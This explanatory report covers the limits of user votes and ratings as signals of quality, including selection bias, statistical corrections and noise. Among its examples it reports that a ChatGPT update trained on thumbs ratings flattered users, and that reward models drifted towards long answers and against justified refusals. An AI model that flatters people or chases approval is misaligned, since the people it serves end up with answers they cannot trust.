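# Limitations of user votes and ratings as a signal of content quality

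## What votes and ratings are and how systems use them

Votes and ratings are users' judgements of what a website, recommender system or chatbot shows them, given as upvotes or downvotes, stars, thumbs up or down, or emoji reactions. Operators use these judgements to rank content and train models. A vote measures how one user responded to an item, which can differ from how good the item is.

OpenAIReview, a tool from a University of Chicago laboratory, reads a research paper and returns a list of comments, each attached to a passage. Users can like or dislike each comment. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that users disliked 283 comments during thirteen weeks in which the tool was on the public web. The researchers had a language model compare each disliked comment with the paper's text and pick the likeliest reason for the dislike. The model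 judged that 109 comments flagged a problem that was not there, 92 were trivial or demanded unreasonable detail, and 63, or 22.3%, were correct points that the user had dismissed, such as a wrong citation or a total that does not match its table. The figure of 63 is rough, because the researchers checked only some of these comments by hand and thought a few were minor, and no expert checked the papers themselves. Most of the dislikes marked faulty comments, but a fair number probably marked correct criticism that the user did not want, and the vote count does not distinguish between them.

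### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and engagement

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user deliberately gives on an item. Implicit feedback is behaviour that engineers take as a sign of preference, such as clicking a link, watching a video or continuing a chat. The usual reason for separating the two, given in *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025), is that explicit feedback is clear but scarce, while implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret, since a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift.

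Researchers differ on which signals they class as explicit feedback and which as implicit. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* classes likes and thumbs as explicit, along with star ratings. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) class likes as implicit, along with clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta also use "implicit" for the Love reaction on the company's chatbot, although a user has to press and hold on a reply and then select a heart. This report counts both likes and Love reactions as explicit feedback, because each is a deliberate judgement on an item.

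Some deliberate behaviour is not a judgement of the content. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), and many described skipping a post quickly, or clicking on one, to steer what the algorithm would offer next. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. It is implicit because the system still has to infer what the user thought of the post.

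Engagement is all measured interaction with content, both explicit and implicit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop of platform staff and academics, counts downvotes as engagement, along with clicks, comments and watch time. A post with high engagement may therefore be one that many people disliked.

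### Three standards of quality

Whether votes are a good signal of quality depends on what quality means, and people use the word for at least three things.

Independent preference is what most people choose when they cannot see anyone else's votes. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) applies a version of this idea to Reddit and Hacker News, where users submit links and vote on them. It defines an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of randomly chosen users and hid scores and comment counts. Neither site shows articles this way, so Stoddard estimates quality from voting records.

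Considered approval is what users endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has a formal relative of this idea, "reflective endorsement", which it writes as

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

Here τ is a course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T, and D_refl is how far the person, judging from those later preferences, still supports what happened. The choice of T matters because someone may enjoy an evening of short videos, regret it the next morning and have no opinion about it a year later. The formula does not specify how to measure D_refl. Survey questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time, which Cunningham and colleagues keep separate from engagement, come closer to measuring it than likes do.

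Merit means an item's accuracy, or its quality as judged by experts, and does not depend on who is reading. A wrong date in an article is still an error even if many people enjoyed the article. Some platforms pay raters to score items for properties such as informativeness, or train a classifier on the raters' labels.

These standards can disagree about a single item. Suppose OpenAIReview correctly tells an author that a total in the text does not match the table. The comment is good by merit. But most authors who get such a comment the night before a deadline might vote it down, even without seeing other votes, which would make it bad by independent preference. A month later, after a referee has found the error, the same authors may well be glad of the comment, which would make it good by considered approval. Considered approval can also differ from merit. For example, many people read horoscopes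 knowing that they have no predictive value, and do not regret it.

### The path of a vote

A vote passes through six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The system shows an item to a user. An item that it never shows can collect no votes, however good it is.
2. The user notices the item. People overlook what sits low on a page.
3. The user decides whether to vote. Those who vote may differ from those who do not.
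4. The user chooses a value. They may misunderstand the question, or move towards the votes they can already see, which researchers call herding.
5. The system adds up the votes or trains a model on them. A single number hides how it came about.
6. The result decides what the system shows next. Errors from the earlier steps then shape the next round of votes.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats the whole process as a closed loop, in which users react to what the system shows them and their reactions become new training data. Small distortions can compound as the loop repeats.

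An article's vote count depends on how many users notice it and how likely those users are to vote for it. Stoddard separates the two with a model borrowed from research on search advertising. A user looks at position j on the page with probability p_j and, having looked, votes for article i with probability q_i. If n people open the page, the expected number of votes is n × p_j × q_i. An article with q = 0.1 in a position where half the visitors look will therefore draw as many votes, on average, as one with q = 0.5 in a position where a tenth of them look. Someone who has only the vote count cannot tell whether five votes came from five viewers or five hundred.

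Chatbot users also have to find the rating buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected popular products with AI features and tested a prototype feedback tool on 13 eBay users. All the participants noticed thumbs below the AI's output, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. Buttons are also harder to find in products that show them only when the user hovers or presses and holds. Some participants thought the thumbs rated the text the AI had just produced, while others thought they rated the whole feature. Some of those asked to imagine a harmful output ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, because they thought a thumb was only a vote. A sample of 13 people from one company's customer panel can't show how common these problems are, but if they are common, a thumbs-down count will miss some of the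 worst failures.

Whether people vote also depends on the kind of reply. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), people chatting with Meta's AI characters often don't rate a reply that asks them to clarify something, but do rate the concrete answer that comes later. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or goodnight. A model that Meta trained to predict thumbs came to favour long answers over clarifying questions, even though a clarifying question may be what the user needed at that point.

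*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) compares three ways to turn P upvotes and N downvotes into one number. Each gives the same number to some rather different sets of votes.

| Measure | Formula | Results it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of upvotes | P | 10 up and 0 down; 10 up and 20 down |
| Difference | P − N | 5 up and 0 down; 50 up and 45 down |
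| Share of upvotes | P / (P + N) | 4 up and 1 down; 40 up and 10 down |

To choose among them, Cheng and colleagues asked 66 paid workers how they would feel if their comment received various combinations of votes. The share of upvotes explained 92% of the variance in the average answers, the difference between upvotes and downvotes 88%, and the number of upvotes 41%. The share is therefore a good measure of how welcome the votes are to the author, but it did much worse as a measure of the writing. Ten other workers read each of 171 comments from news sites, without the author's name, and labelled it good if a user would want to read it or it contributed to the discussion, and bad otherwise. The share of upvotes explained only 12% of the variance in these labels. Some of the gap may come from context that the voters had and the workers lacked, since the workers were outsiders who read each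 comment on its own. The researchers' explanation is that a community's view of the author affects the votes.

### Notation

Three variables, defined for an item that a system has shown to a user, are enough to state most of these problems. Y is the item's true quality, 1 for good and 0 for bad, by whichever of the three standards is in use. R is 1 if the user votes on the item and 0 if not. F is the value of the vote, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, with more values on a star scale. F exists only when R = 1.

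The response rate is then P(R = 1), and the share of upvotes is P(F = 1 | R = 1), the probability that a vote is positive given that someone cast one. The operator usually wants to know P(Y = 1). In the OpenAIReview trial, users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, a response rate of 2.5%. Of those votes, 407 were likes, so the share of upvotes was 59%.

Concluding that 59% of the comments were good requires assuming that votes match quality (F = Y) and that the comments with votes were neither better nor worse than the rest. The 63 correct but disliked comments (F = 0, but Y = 1 by merit) count against the first assumption. The second cannot be tested from the votes alone, because 26,897 comments have no F value. If every comment had received a vote, the share of likes could have been anywhere between 1.5% and 99%.

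Some sites record only upvotes for stories. Hacker News readers can upvote a story but not downvote it, so the votes don't distinguish a reader who hated the story from one who never saw it.

### Training on votes

Adding up votes gives each item one score, the same for every user. A recommender system instead predicts how a particular user will respond to a particular item. In matrix factorisation, a method many modern systems build on, the system holds a list of numbers for each user and another for each item, typically 20 to 100 entries long. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until these sums fit users' past reactions, and the system then shows each user the items with the highest predicted scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that on large platforms the core of the ranking is usually a weighted sum of several such predictions,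 for example of a click and of a like, so an explicit vote is only one of many inputs.

For chatbots the equivalent is a reward model, a model trained to predict how people would judge an output. Han and colleagues trained one on a million examples, each with a stretch of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the user gave the reply a Love reaction and 0 if not. The model estimates the probability that a new reply will get a Love. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies normally combine several reward signals. Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for Love. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar procedure. For the ChatGPT update of April 2025,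 the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot was flattering people.

Meta's data labels a reply 0 whenever it has no Love reaction (a heart), whether the user disliked it or simply did not react, although the notation distinguishes the two cases. Only about one message in a thousand received a Love, so nearly all the zeros must come from users who did not react. As a result, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

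A few wrong labels can greatly change what a reward model learns. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 examples labelled according to how users replied to a chatbot. Users sometimes objected to a correct refusal, and the researchers used another language model to find and fix about 572 such cases, or 0.3% of the data. They tested a smaller version of their reward model on sensitive requests, where a refusal should score higher than an answer. It got 90.4% of these right when trained with the corrected labels, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, the uncorrected model did better, with 97.0% right compared with 72.0%. It had in effect learned to prefer answering to refusing, whatever the request. These labels came from written replies, but a thumbs-down on a correct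 refusal would introduce the same error into training.

### Why systems use votes

Systems use votes partly because they cost little to collect. An audit or a round of expert review takes time and money and cannot run continuously, while votes arrive as long as people use the product. Of the 40 products with AI features that Frik and colleagues inspected, 32 asked users for feedback, most often through thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

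Votes and ratings also come from the people who use the product. Companies have traditionally trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. There is some evidence that feedback from a wide range of users helps. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users did consistently better on a standard test.

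Perhaps the best reason to use votes is that they cover cases with no known correct answer. A company can check a chatbot's arithmetic against an answer key, but there is no key for a birthday speech or a film recommendation. Much expert work has no key either. Nguyen and colleagues had to plant errors in papers to measure how many OpenAIReview catches, because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a real paper. For the papers that users uploaded, they had votes, and sorting the dislikes suggested that the tool's main weakness was false alarms and nitpicking. Even after the April 2025 update, OpenAI called thumbs data "often useful", saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

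## Few people vote, and they are not typical

Most people never rate what a product shows them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of its replies (0.6%), or roughly one vote for every two programmers. Users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of its reports (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026). The rates for OpenAIReview's comments and Meta's Love reactions were similarly low. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to motivation, since people gain little by interrupting their work to press a button.

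A low response rate causes two problems. When there are few votes, chance has a large effect on the score. And when the people who vote, or the cases they vote on, differ from the rest, the score is wrong in a consistent direction, which is called selection bias. Collecting more votes in the same way reduces the effect of chance but not the bias.

### Few votes make a score noisy

Suppose one comment has 9 upvotes out of 10 votes and another has 80 out of 100. The first has a higher share of upvotes, 90% compared with 80%, but ten votes are weak evidence. One more downvote would lower the first comment's share to 82%, while the second's would fall only to 79%.

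A common remedy is to rank items by the bottom of a confidence interval instead of by the share itself. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a version in 1927 that works well with small counts. Its lower bound is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

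where p̂ is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 upvotes out of 10, the top of the fraction is 0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267 = 0.825 and the bottom is 1.384, which gives about 0.60. For 80 out of 100 the result is about 0.71, so the second comment ranks higher.

| Upvotes and votes | Share of upvotes | Wilson interval at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.21 to 1.00 |
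| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 0.77 to 0.82 |

Ranking by the lower bound puts new items at a disadvantage. A comment whose only vote is an upvote scores 0.21, while a comment that 60 out of 100 voters disliked scores 0.31. A site that shows low-ranked comments to few people may never collect enough votes to show that the new comment is good.

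The Wilson bound corrects only for small numbers of votes. It treats the votes as a random sample of the opinions the site is trying to measure, and as the number of votes grows, it approaches the observed share of upvotes, whether or not the voters are typical.

### Unrepresentative votes make a score wrong

In the notation of the previous section, Y is an item's true quality, R is whether the user votes, and F is the value of the vote. To isolate the effect of who votes, assume that every vote is accurate, so that F = Y whenever there is a vote. The share of upvotes then estimates P(Y = 1 | R = 1), the quality of the items that drew a vote, and not P(Y = 1), the quality of all the items. Write q for P(Y = 1), r₁ for the response rate on good items and r₀ for the response rate on bad ones. Bayes' rule gives

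$$P(Y=1 \mid R=1) = \frac{q\,r_1}{q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0}$$

If r₁ and r₀ are equal, they cancel and the share of upvotes equals the true quality, q. Otherwise the share differs from q, unless all the items are good or all are bad.

A hypothetical chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 80% are good. Users vote on 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, and every vote is correct. The 8,000 good answers get 80 thumbs up, and the 2,000 bad answers get 100 thumbs down. Only 80 of the 180 votes are thumbs up, so 44% of the answers appear to be good, rather than 80%.

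An operator who knew both response rates could correct for this bias. Each thumbs-up represents 100 good answers, because only one in 100 drew a vote, and each thumbs-down represents 20 bad ones. The 80 thumbs-up therefore represent 8,000 good answers and the 100 thumbs-down represent 2,000 bad ones, which gives the true figure of 80% good answers.

Collecting more votes would not help. With 180 votes, the Wilson interval runs from about 37% to 52%, which already excludes the true value. If the chatbot gave a hundred times as many answers and users behaved the same way, the interval would narrow to between 43.7% and 45.2%. A campaign that persuaded ten times as many users to vote would also leave the share at 44% if it raised both response rates in proportion, because the rates affect the share only through their ratio.

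But the operator does not know the response rates and cannot work them out from the votes. The counts would be the same if 44% of the answers were good and users voted on good and bad answers at the same rate of 1.8%. Many other combinations would also produce these counts.

| True quality | Response rate, good answers | Response rate, bad answers | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
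| 20% | 4.0% | 1.25% | 80 | 100 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 80 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 80 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% | 80 | 100 |

The operator has two observed counts but three unknown quantities (q, r₁ and r₀), and so cannot tell from votes alone which row is true. The operator also needs information about either the quality of answers that drew no vote or how people decide to vote.

### Which way the votes lean

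Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. Other gaps do less harm. For example, suppose people rate a chatbot's coding answers more often than its poems, but rate good and bad answers equally often within each subject. The operator can then calculate a score for each subject and weight it by that subject's share of all answers. This weighting doesn't help if the people who vote on poems are mostly those who got bad ones.

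Some of the best evidence on missing ratings comes from LaunchCast, an internet radio service that Yahoo ran in the 2000s. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked its listeners to rate ten songs each, picked at random from a set of 1,000 (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). The random songs received far fewer four-star and five-star ratings than the songs the same people had rated in ordinary use. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference did not arise because people were harsher in the study.

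The random ratings let the researchers estimate how likely a listener was to have rated a song, depending on how many stars they would give it, which ordinary ratings alone cannot show. For each star value, they took the share of all listener-song pairs that had that rating in ordinary use and divided it by that value's share of the random ratings. The chance was 1.4% for songs a listener would give one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. Listeners were thus 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star.

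These percentages combine the chance that the station played the song with the chance that the listener then rated it. The first probably explains much of the gap. In a survey of 5,400 of the participants, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated, and 37% of songs they felt neutral about. People who joined a study of ratings may overstate how often they rate. But if their answers are even roughly right, bad ratings were scarce mainly because LaunchCast used past ratings to choose what to play, so listeners seldom heard songs they would hate.

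Star ratings for products often form a J shape, with many fives, some ones and little in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, attribute this to two kinds of selection. People mostly buy what they expect to like, so many who would dislike a product never review it. Buyers who are delighted or angry are also more likely to write a review than those who find the product acceptable. When the researchers had everyone in an experiment review the same music CD, the ratings formed a single peak, with 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. The CD's ratings on Amazon were J-shaped and had a higher average. The average of J-shaped ratings can fall on a value that hardly any reviewer chose, and it is not a reliable guide to what a typical buyer would think.

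Positivity bias means that people are more likely to rate what they like. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) defines popularity bias as the case where the chance of a rating depends on the item, and multifactorial bias as the case where it depends on both the item and the rating. One cannot tell from a lopsided set of ratings which of these biases produced it. If only a few songs are good and people rate only what they like, those songs will collect most of the ratings, even though nobody favoured them for being popular. High ratings will also be over-represented if people mainly rate famous songs and famous songs tend to be good, even though nobody withheld a low rating.

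The two tendencies occur together in practice. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets of ratings, covering books, films, restaurants and local businesses, and found that high ratings were concentrated on popular items in all of them. In the film data, from the recommendation site MovieLens, about 20% of the films received about 65% of the ratings. A recommender trained on such data has many high ratings for a few items and very little evidence of any kind about the rest.

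Mansoury and colleagues replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. If an item's ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the 4 becomes 67 on a scale of 100, but if they are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the 4 becomes 17. Most of the recommendation algorithms they tested spread their recommendations over more items when given percentiles. For one algorithm on the film data, a measure of how evenly items appeared rose by 76%, while ranking accuracy fell by 8%. The method does not estimate the missing ratings. It also removes useful information along with the bias, since some popular films are popular because they are good.

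Chatbot ratings may instead lean negative, because users have a reason to react to a bad answer but can move on after a good one. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of programmers' messages after each reply from an AI assistant. About 7% of the messages were negative and 1% positive. The researchers suggest that users can get a better reply by complaining but usually gain nothing from praise. Thumbs ratings don't always follow the same pattern as these written messages. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about three quarters of the thumbs in October and November 2024 were up.

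Votes can be biased towards complaints even when most of them are thumbs up. If 95% of Claude's answers were good, a thumbs-up share of three quarters would mean that users who got a bad answer were about six times as likely to vote as those who got a good one. If 60% were good, the same share would mean that users who got a good answer were twice as likely to vote. Finding the direction of the bias requires at least a good estimate of the answers' true quality.

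### Weighting votes by their response rate

The correction in the chatbot example is a case of inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a given item draws a vote from a given user, and the method divides each vote by it. If p_i is the propensity for item i and N is the number of items shown, the estimate of average quality is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\frac{F_i}{p_i}$$

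The formula works because item i enters the sum with probability p_i and contributes F_i / p_i when it does. Its average contribution is therefore p_i × F_i / p_i = F_i, the same as if everyone voted. Engineers can use the same weights to train a recommender. Training normally reduces the average error on the observed ratings, and dividing each error by the rating's propensity makes that average represent the missing ratings too.

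The propensities have to come from somewhere. Huang and colleagues describe a standard way to estimate them from a small set of ratings on randomly chosen items, again using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R=1 \mid Y=v) = \frac{P(Y=v \mid R=1)\,P(R=1)}{P(Y=v)}$$

Both terms in the numerator come from the votes, and the denominator comes from the random sample. In the chatbot example, if a random sample shows that 80% of answers are good, the response rate for good answers is 0.444 × 0.018 / 0.8, or 1%, as it should be.

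An operator who only wants to know the overall quality could use the random sample alone. If experts judged 400 answers chosen at random, the result would usually be within four percentage points of the truth, compared with the 36-point error of the 180 votes. The weights are useful when a small sample is not enough, such as for predicting which of thousands of songs a particular listener would like.

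Knowing the response rates can help a great deal for that purpose. Marlin and colleagues trained one model that ignored why ratings were missing and another that used their estimated response rate for each star value. The second model infers the likely values of missing ratings instead of weighting the ones it has, but it needs the same information. On the randomly chosen songs, its average error was 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for the first model. Much of this gain disappeared when the model had to learn the response rates itself, starting from the researchers' estimates. It tended to infer that nearly all the missing ratings were two stars. As with the chatbot's 180 votes, no one could tell from the ordinary ratings that this was wrong.

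The usual test of a recommender can hide the benefit of accounting for missing ratings. Engineers set aside some of the ratings that users gave in ordinary use and check how well the system predicts them. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested models on LaunchCast ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate and of songs picked at random. A model that ignored the missing ratings predicted best on the chosen songs, but the two models that accounted for them were better at both predicting ratings and ranking songs on the random ones. A recommender mostly judges items that the user has not rated, so the random songs are the more relevant test, but few companies have such data.

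Even with a random sample, inverse propensity weighting can fail in several ways. The simplest is that small propensities make the estimate noisy again. In the chatbot example, each thumbs-up counts for 100 answers. The number of thumbs-up varies by about nine between batches of 10,000 answers, which by the formula above moves the estimate by nine percentage points. A common response is to set a floor τ and use it in place of any smaller propensity. Huang and colleagues note that raising the floor reduces the noise but brings the result closer to the plain average.

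The propensities may also be estimated from the wrong factors. Huang and colleagues found that correcting for popularity alone, or for positivity alone, works well only when that factor dominates. Correcting for both was more reliable across their experiments, but it requires an estimate for every combination of item and star value. Most items have too few ratings to keep those estimates stable, so Huang and colleagues had to smooth them.

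A harder difficulty is that something the operator has not recorded may affect both who votes and how they vote. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives the example of a user's salary. Well-paid users might book expensive hotels more often and also judge them differently, so a booking site that does not know anyone's income will get the propensities wrong. A popular refinement, the doubly robust estimator, does not escape this. It starts from a predicted vote f̂_i for every item and uses the real votes to correct the predictions:

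$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[\hat f_i + \frac{R_i\,(F_i-\hat f_i)}{p_i}\right]$$

The result is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but an unrecorded cause can make both wrong. Li's method instead allows for a range of possible propensities around each estimate and trains the recommender to do well even in the worst case within that range. The range is narrower where the recorded data predict well who will respond, on the assumption that hidden causes matter less there. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has the data to check it.

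Finally, some ratings have no chance of appearing at all. If vegetarians never review steakhouses, their propensity is zero and there is nothing to weight. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, drop the requirement that every rating could have appeared, and also the usual assumption that one rating's presence tells nothing about another's. To estimate what a user would think of a film, their method proceeds in three steps:

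1. It finds other people who rated that film and who, along with the user, also rated a common set of other films.
2. It looks for a weighted mixture of those people whose ratings match the user's on the common films.
3. It applies the same mixture to their ratings of the film in question.

In simulations where some ratings could never appear, this method had a lower average error than two standard methods with corrections for bias, but its results varied more between trials. It depends on finding a mixture of raters who together share the user's tastes. If only enthusiastic meat-eaters have reviewed a steakhouse, their ratings may not help much in predicting a vegetarian's opinion, however they are combined.

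### Estimating a chatbot's quality from sparse thumbs

Chatbot operators often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes but no random sample of judged answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether general knowledge of how people cast these votes can replace such a sample. The study used UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, and counted answers scoring at least 7 as good. About 62% of the answers met that threshold.

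The researchers then simulated the users. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and gave each topic its own chance, between 2% and 12%, that a good answer would draw a vote. They also set how much more likely bad answers were to draw a vote than good ones in each topic, and varied the highest ratio allowed from 1:1 to 30:1. Every simulated vote was accurate, as in the worked example above.

Their best model started by loosely assuming that users vote on roughly 7% of good answers and are roughly two and a half times as likely to vote on a bad one. It could revise both assumptions for each topic, and it started with no such assumption about quality. The table shows how far three estimates were from the true figure, in percentage points.

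| Highest ratio of response rates, bad to good | Plain average of votes | Inverse propensity weighting by topic | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The plain average's error ranged from 2.5 to 43 points in the detailed results, although the abstract gives the range as 25 to 43. The model with prior knowledge missed by 4 to 13 points throughout. Weighting by topic was almost exact when good and bad answers received votes equally often, but poor otherwise, because it used one response rate for all the answers in a topic. At the 10:1 setting, four other statistical models without the prior knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points. One of them overestimated the share of good answers, putting it at 85%. Greater complexity did not help these models because each topic still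 supplied only two counts for three unknowns.

Prior knowledge makes estimates worse when it is wrong. The best model was built on the assumption that users are biased towards complaints. At the 1:1 setting, where there was no such bias, its error was five times that of the plain average. It did well at other settings partly because its assumptions matched the simulation. The simulated response rate for good answers averaged 7%, the same value used in the model. Simulated users also voted on 17% of answers at the 10:1 setting, many times the rates for Google's coding assistant or Asta, so a real operator would have fewer votes to work with.

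Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can set the two expectations from a dashboard, without judging any answers. The operator provisionally assumes that half the answers are good. The response rate for good answers is then twice the number of thumbs up per answer, and the ratio is the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. The researchers argue that the expectations are loose enough to allow for an error in this assumption. In the worked example, however, the method gives a ratio of 100 / 80 = 1.25, when the true ratio is 5. The model would start with hardly any bias assumed, and the votes alone could not correct this. The researchers also recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged, which would be a safer basis for the expectations too.

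The researchers also mention a real deployment in which the plain average put quality at 34% and the corrected figure was 83%. Both numbers come from a 2025 filing by Morandi and another colleague, published to put the method on public record. The simulation does not confirm them. It also does not show that unhappy users vote more often, because the researchers built that assumption into it.

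## What a single rating measures

Even if everyone voted, each vote would still need interpreting. Two people can give a film three and a half stars for different reasons, some of which have little to do with the film.

### Four parts of a rating

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, treat a rating as the sum of four terms. With F again standing for the value of a vote, the rating that user i gives item m is

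$$F_{im} = a_m + g_i + t_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

- a_m is the item's common appeal, the part that everyone's rating of it shares.
- g_i is the user's generosity, meaning how high or low they tend to rate things in general.
- t_im is the personal match, or how much better or worse the item suits this user than the first two terms would suggest.
- ε_im is the noise of the occasion. It includes the user's mood, the company they were in, and the difficulty of turning an experience into a number of stars.

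Suppose a musical has a common appeal of 3.6 stars. A generous user (+0.4) who dislikes musicals (−0.8) but watches it on a good evening (+0.3) gives it 3.5. A strict user (−0.4) gives the same rating to a thriller with a common appeal of 3.0, because it suits them unusually well (+0.9). The two ratings don't show that the musical's common appeal is 0.6 stars higher.

If everyone rated everything, an item's average rating would be close to its common appeal. Generosity and personal match are differences from the average user, so they cancel out over the whole population, and the noise mostly cancels too. The average would then be close to independent preference, although, as with J-shaped ratings, it would not show how much people disagree.

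With fewer ratings, a system can try to correct for a user's generosity by subtracting that user's average rating. This works less well for people who choose films carefully, since their averages are high partly because the films they watch are good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is harder to break down than a star rating because it records only whether the user liked the film enough to press thumbs-up, and that threshold differs between users.

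A film's common appeal and the rater's generosity may explain only a small part of a rating. Chen and colleagues estimated both from earlier data and found that together they correlated at 0.41 with 551 MovieLens ratings, which corresponds to about 17% of the variance. The share might be higher for randomly chosen films, since people mostly watch films they expect to like. Members' own forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the ratings. Nobody can forecast noise, so this suggests that much of the remaining variance comes from the personal match between film and viewer.

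### How consistently people rate

The simplest way to measure noise in ratings is to ask people to rate the same thing twice. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examines how users of recommender systems may rate the same item differently on different occasions.

More recently, in 2023 and 2024, the MovieLens homepage sometimes showed members a film they had already rated and let them rate it again. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases, from 615 members, in which the earlier rating was at least thirty days old. The typical gap was three years. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time, on a scale with ten possible values. For pairs of films rated by the same member, the old and new ratings put the films in the same order 86% of the time.

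If people's tastes had not changed and the noise on the two occasions was unrelated, a correlation of 0.86 would mean that 14% of the variance in ratings is noise. For ratings with a standard deviation of one star, the noise would have a standard deviation of √0.14, or about 0.37 stars. Even a recommender with exact values for the other three terms would have a typical error of about that size, a limit researchers call the magic barrier.

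The 14% is a rough figure. Some members' tastes probably changed over three years, which would overstate the noise. Others may have repeated a rating they remembered, which would understate it.

Noise of this size has little effect on an item's average, since averaging 100 ratings reduces it to a tenth. It matters more when a system estimates one person's taste, because the system usually has only one rating from that person for each film.

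### Displayed predictions pull ratings towards them

Many recommender systems show users a predicted rating before asking for their own. The prediction can act as an anchor, meaning that users start from it and do not adjust far enough.

An early experiment, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but when they saw a false prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to shift toward it. They had watched the films some time ago, so they may have relied on the prediction because they no longer remembered the films well.

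In the first experiment in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), 206 paid participants watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 right afterward. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Some were told that the prediction came from a system in an early stage of development.

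| Source of the prediction and when viewers saw it | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system, before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Recommender system, after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| System in early development, before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 |

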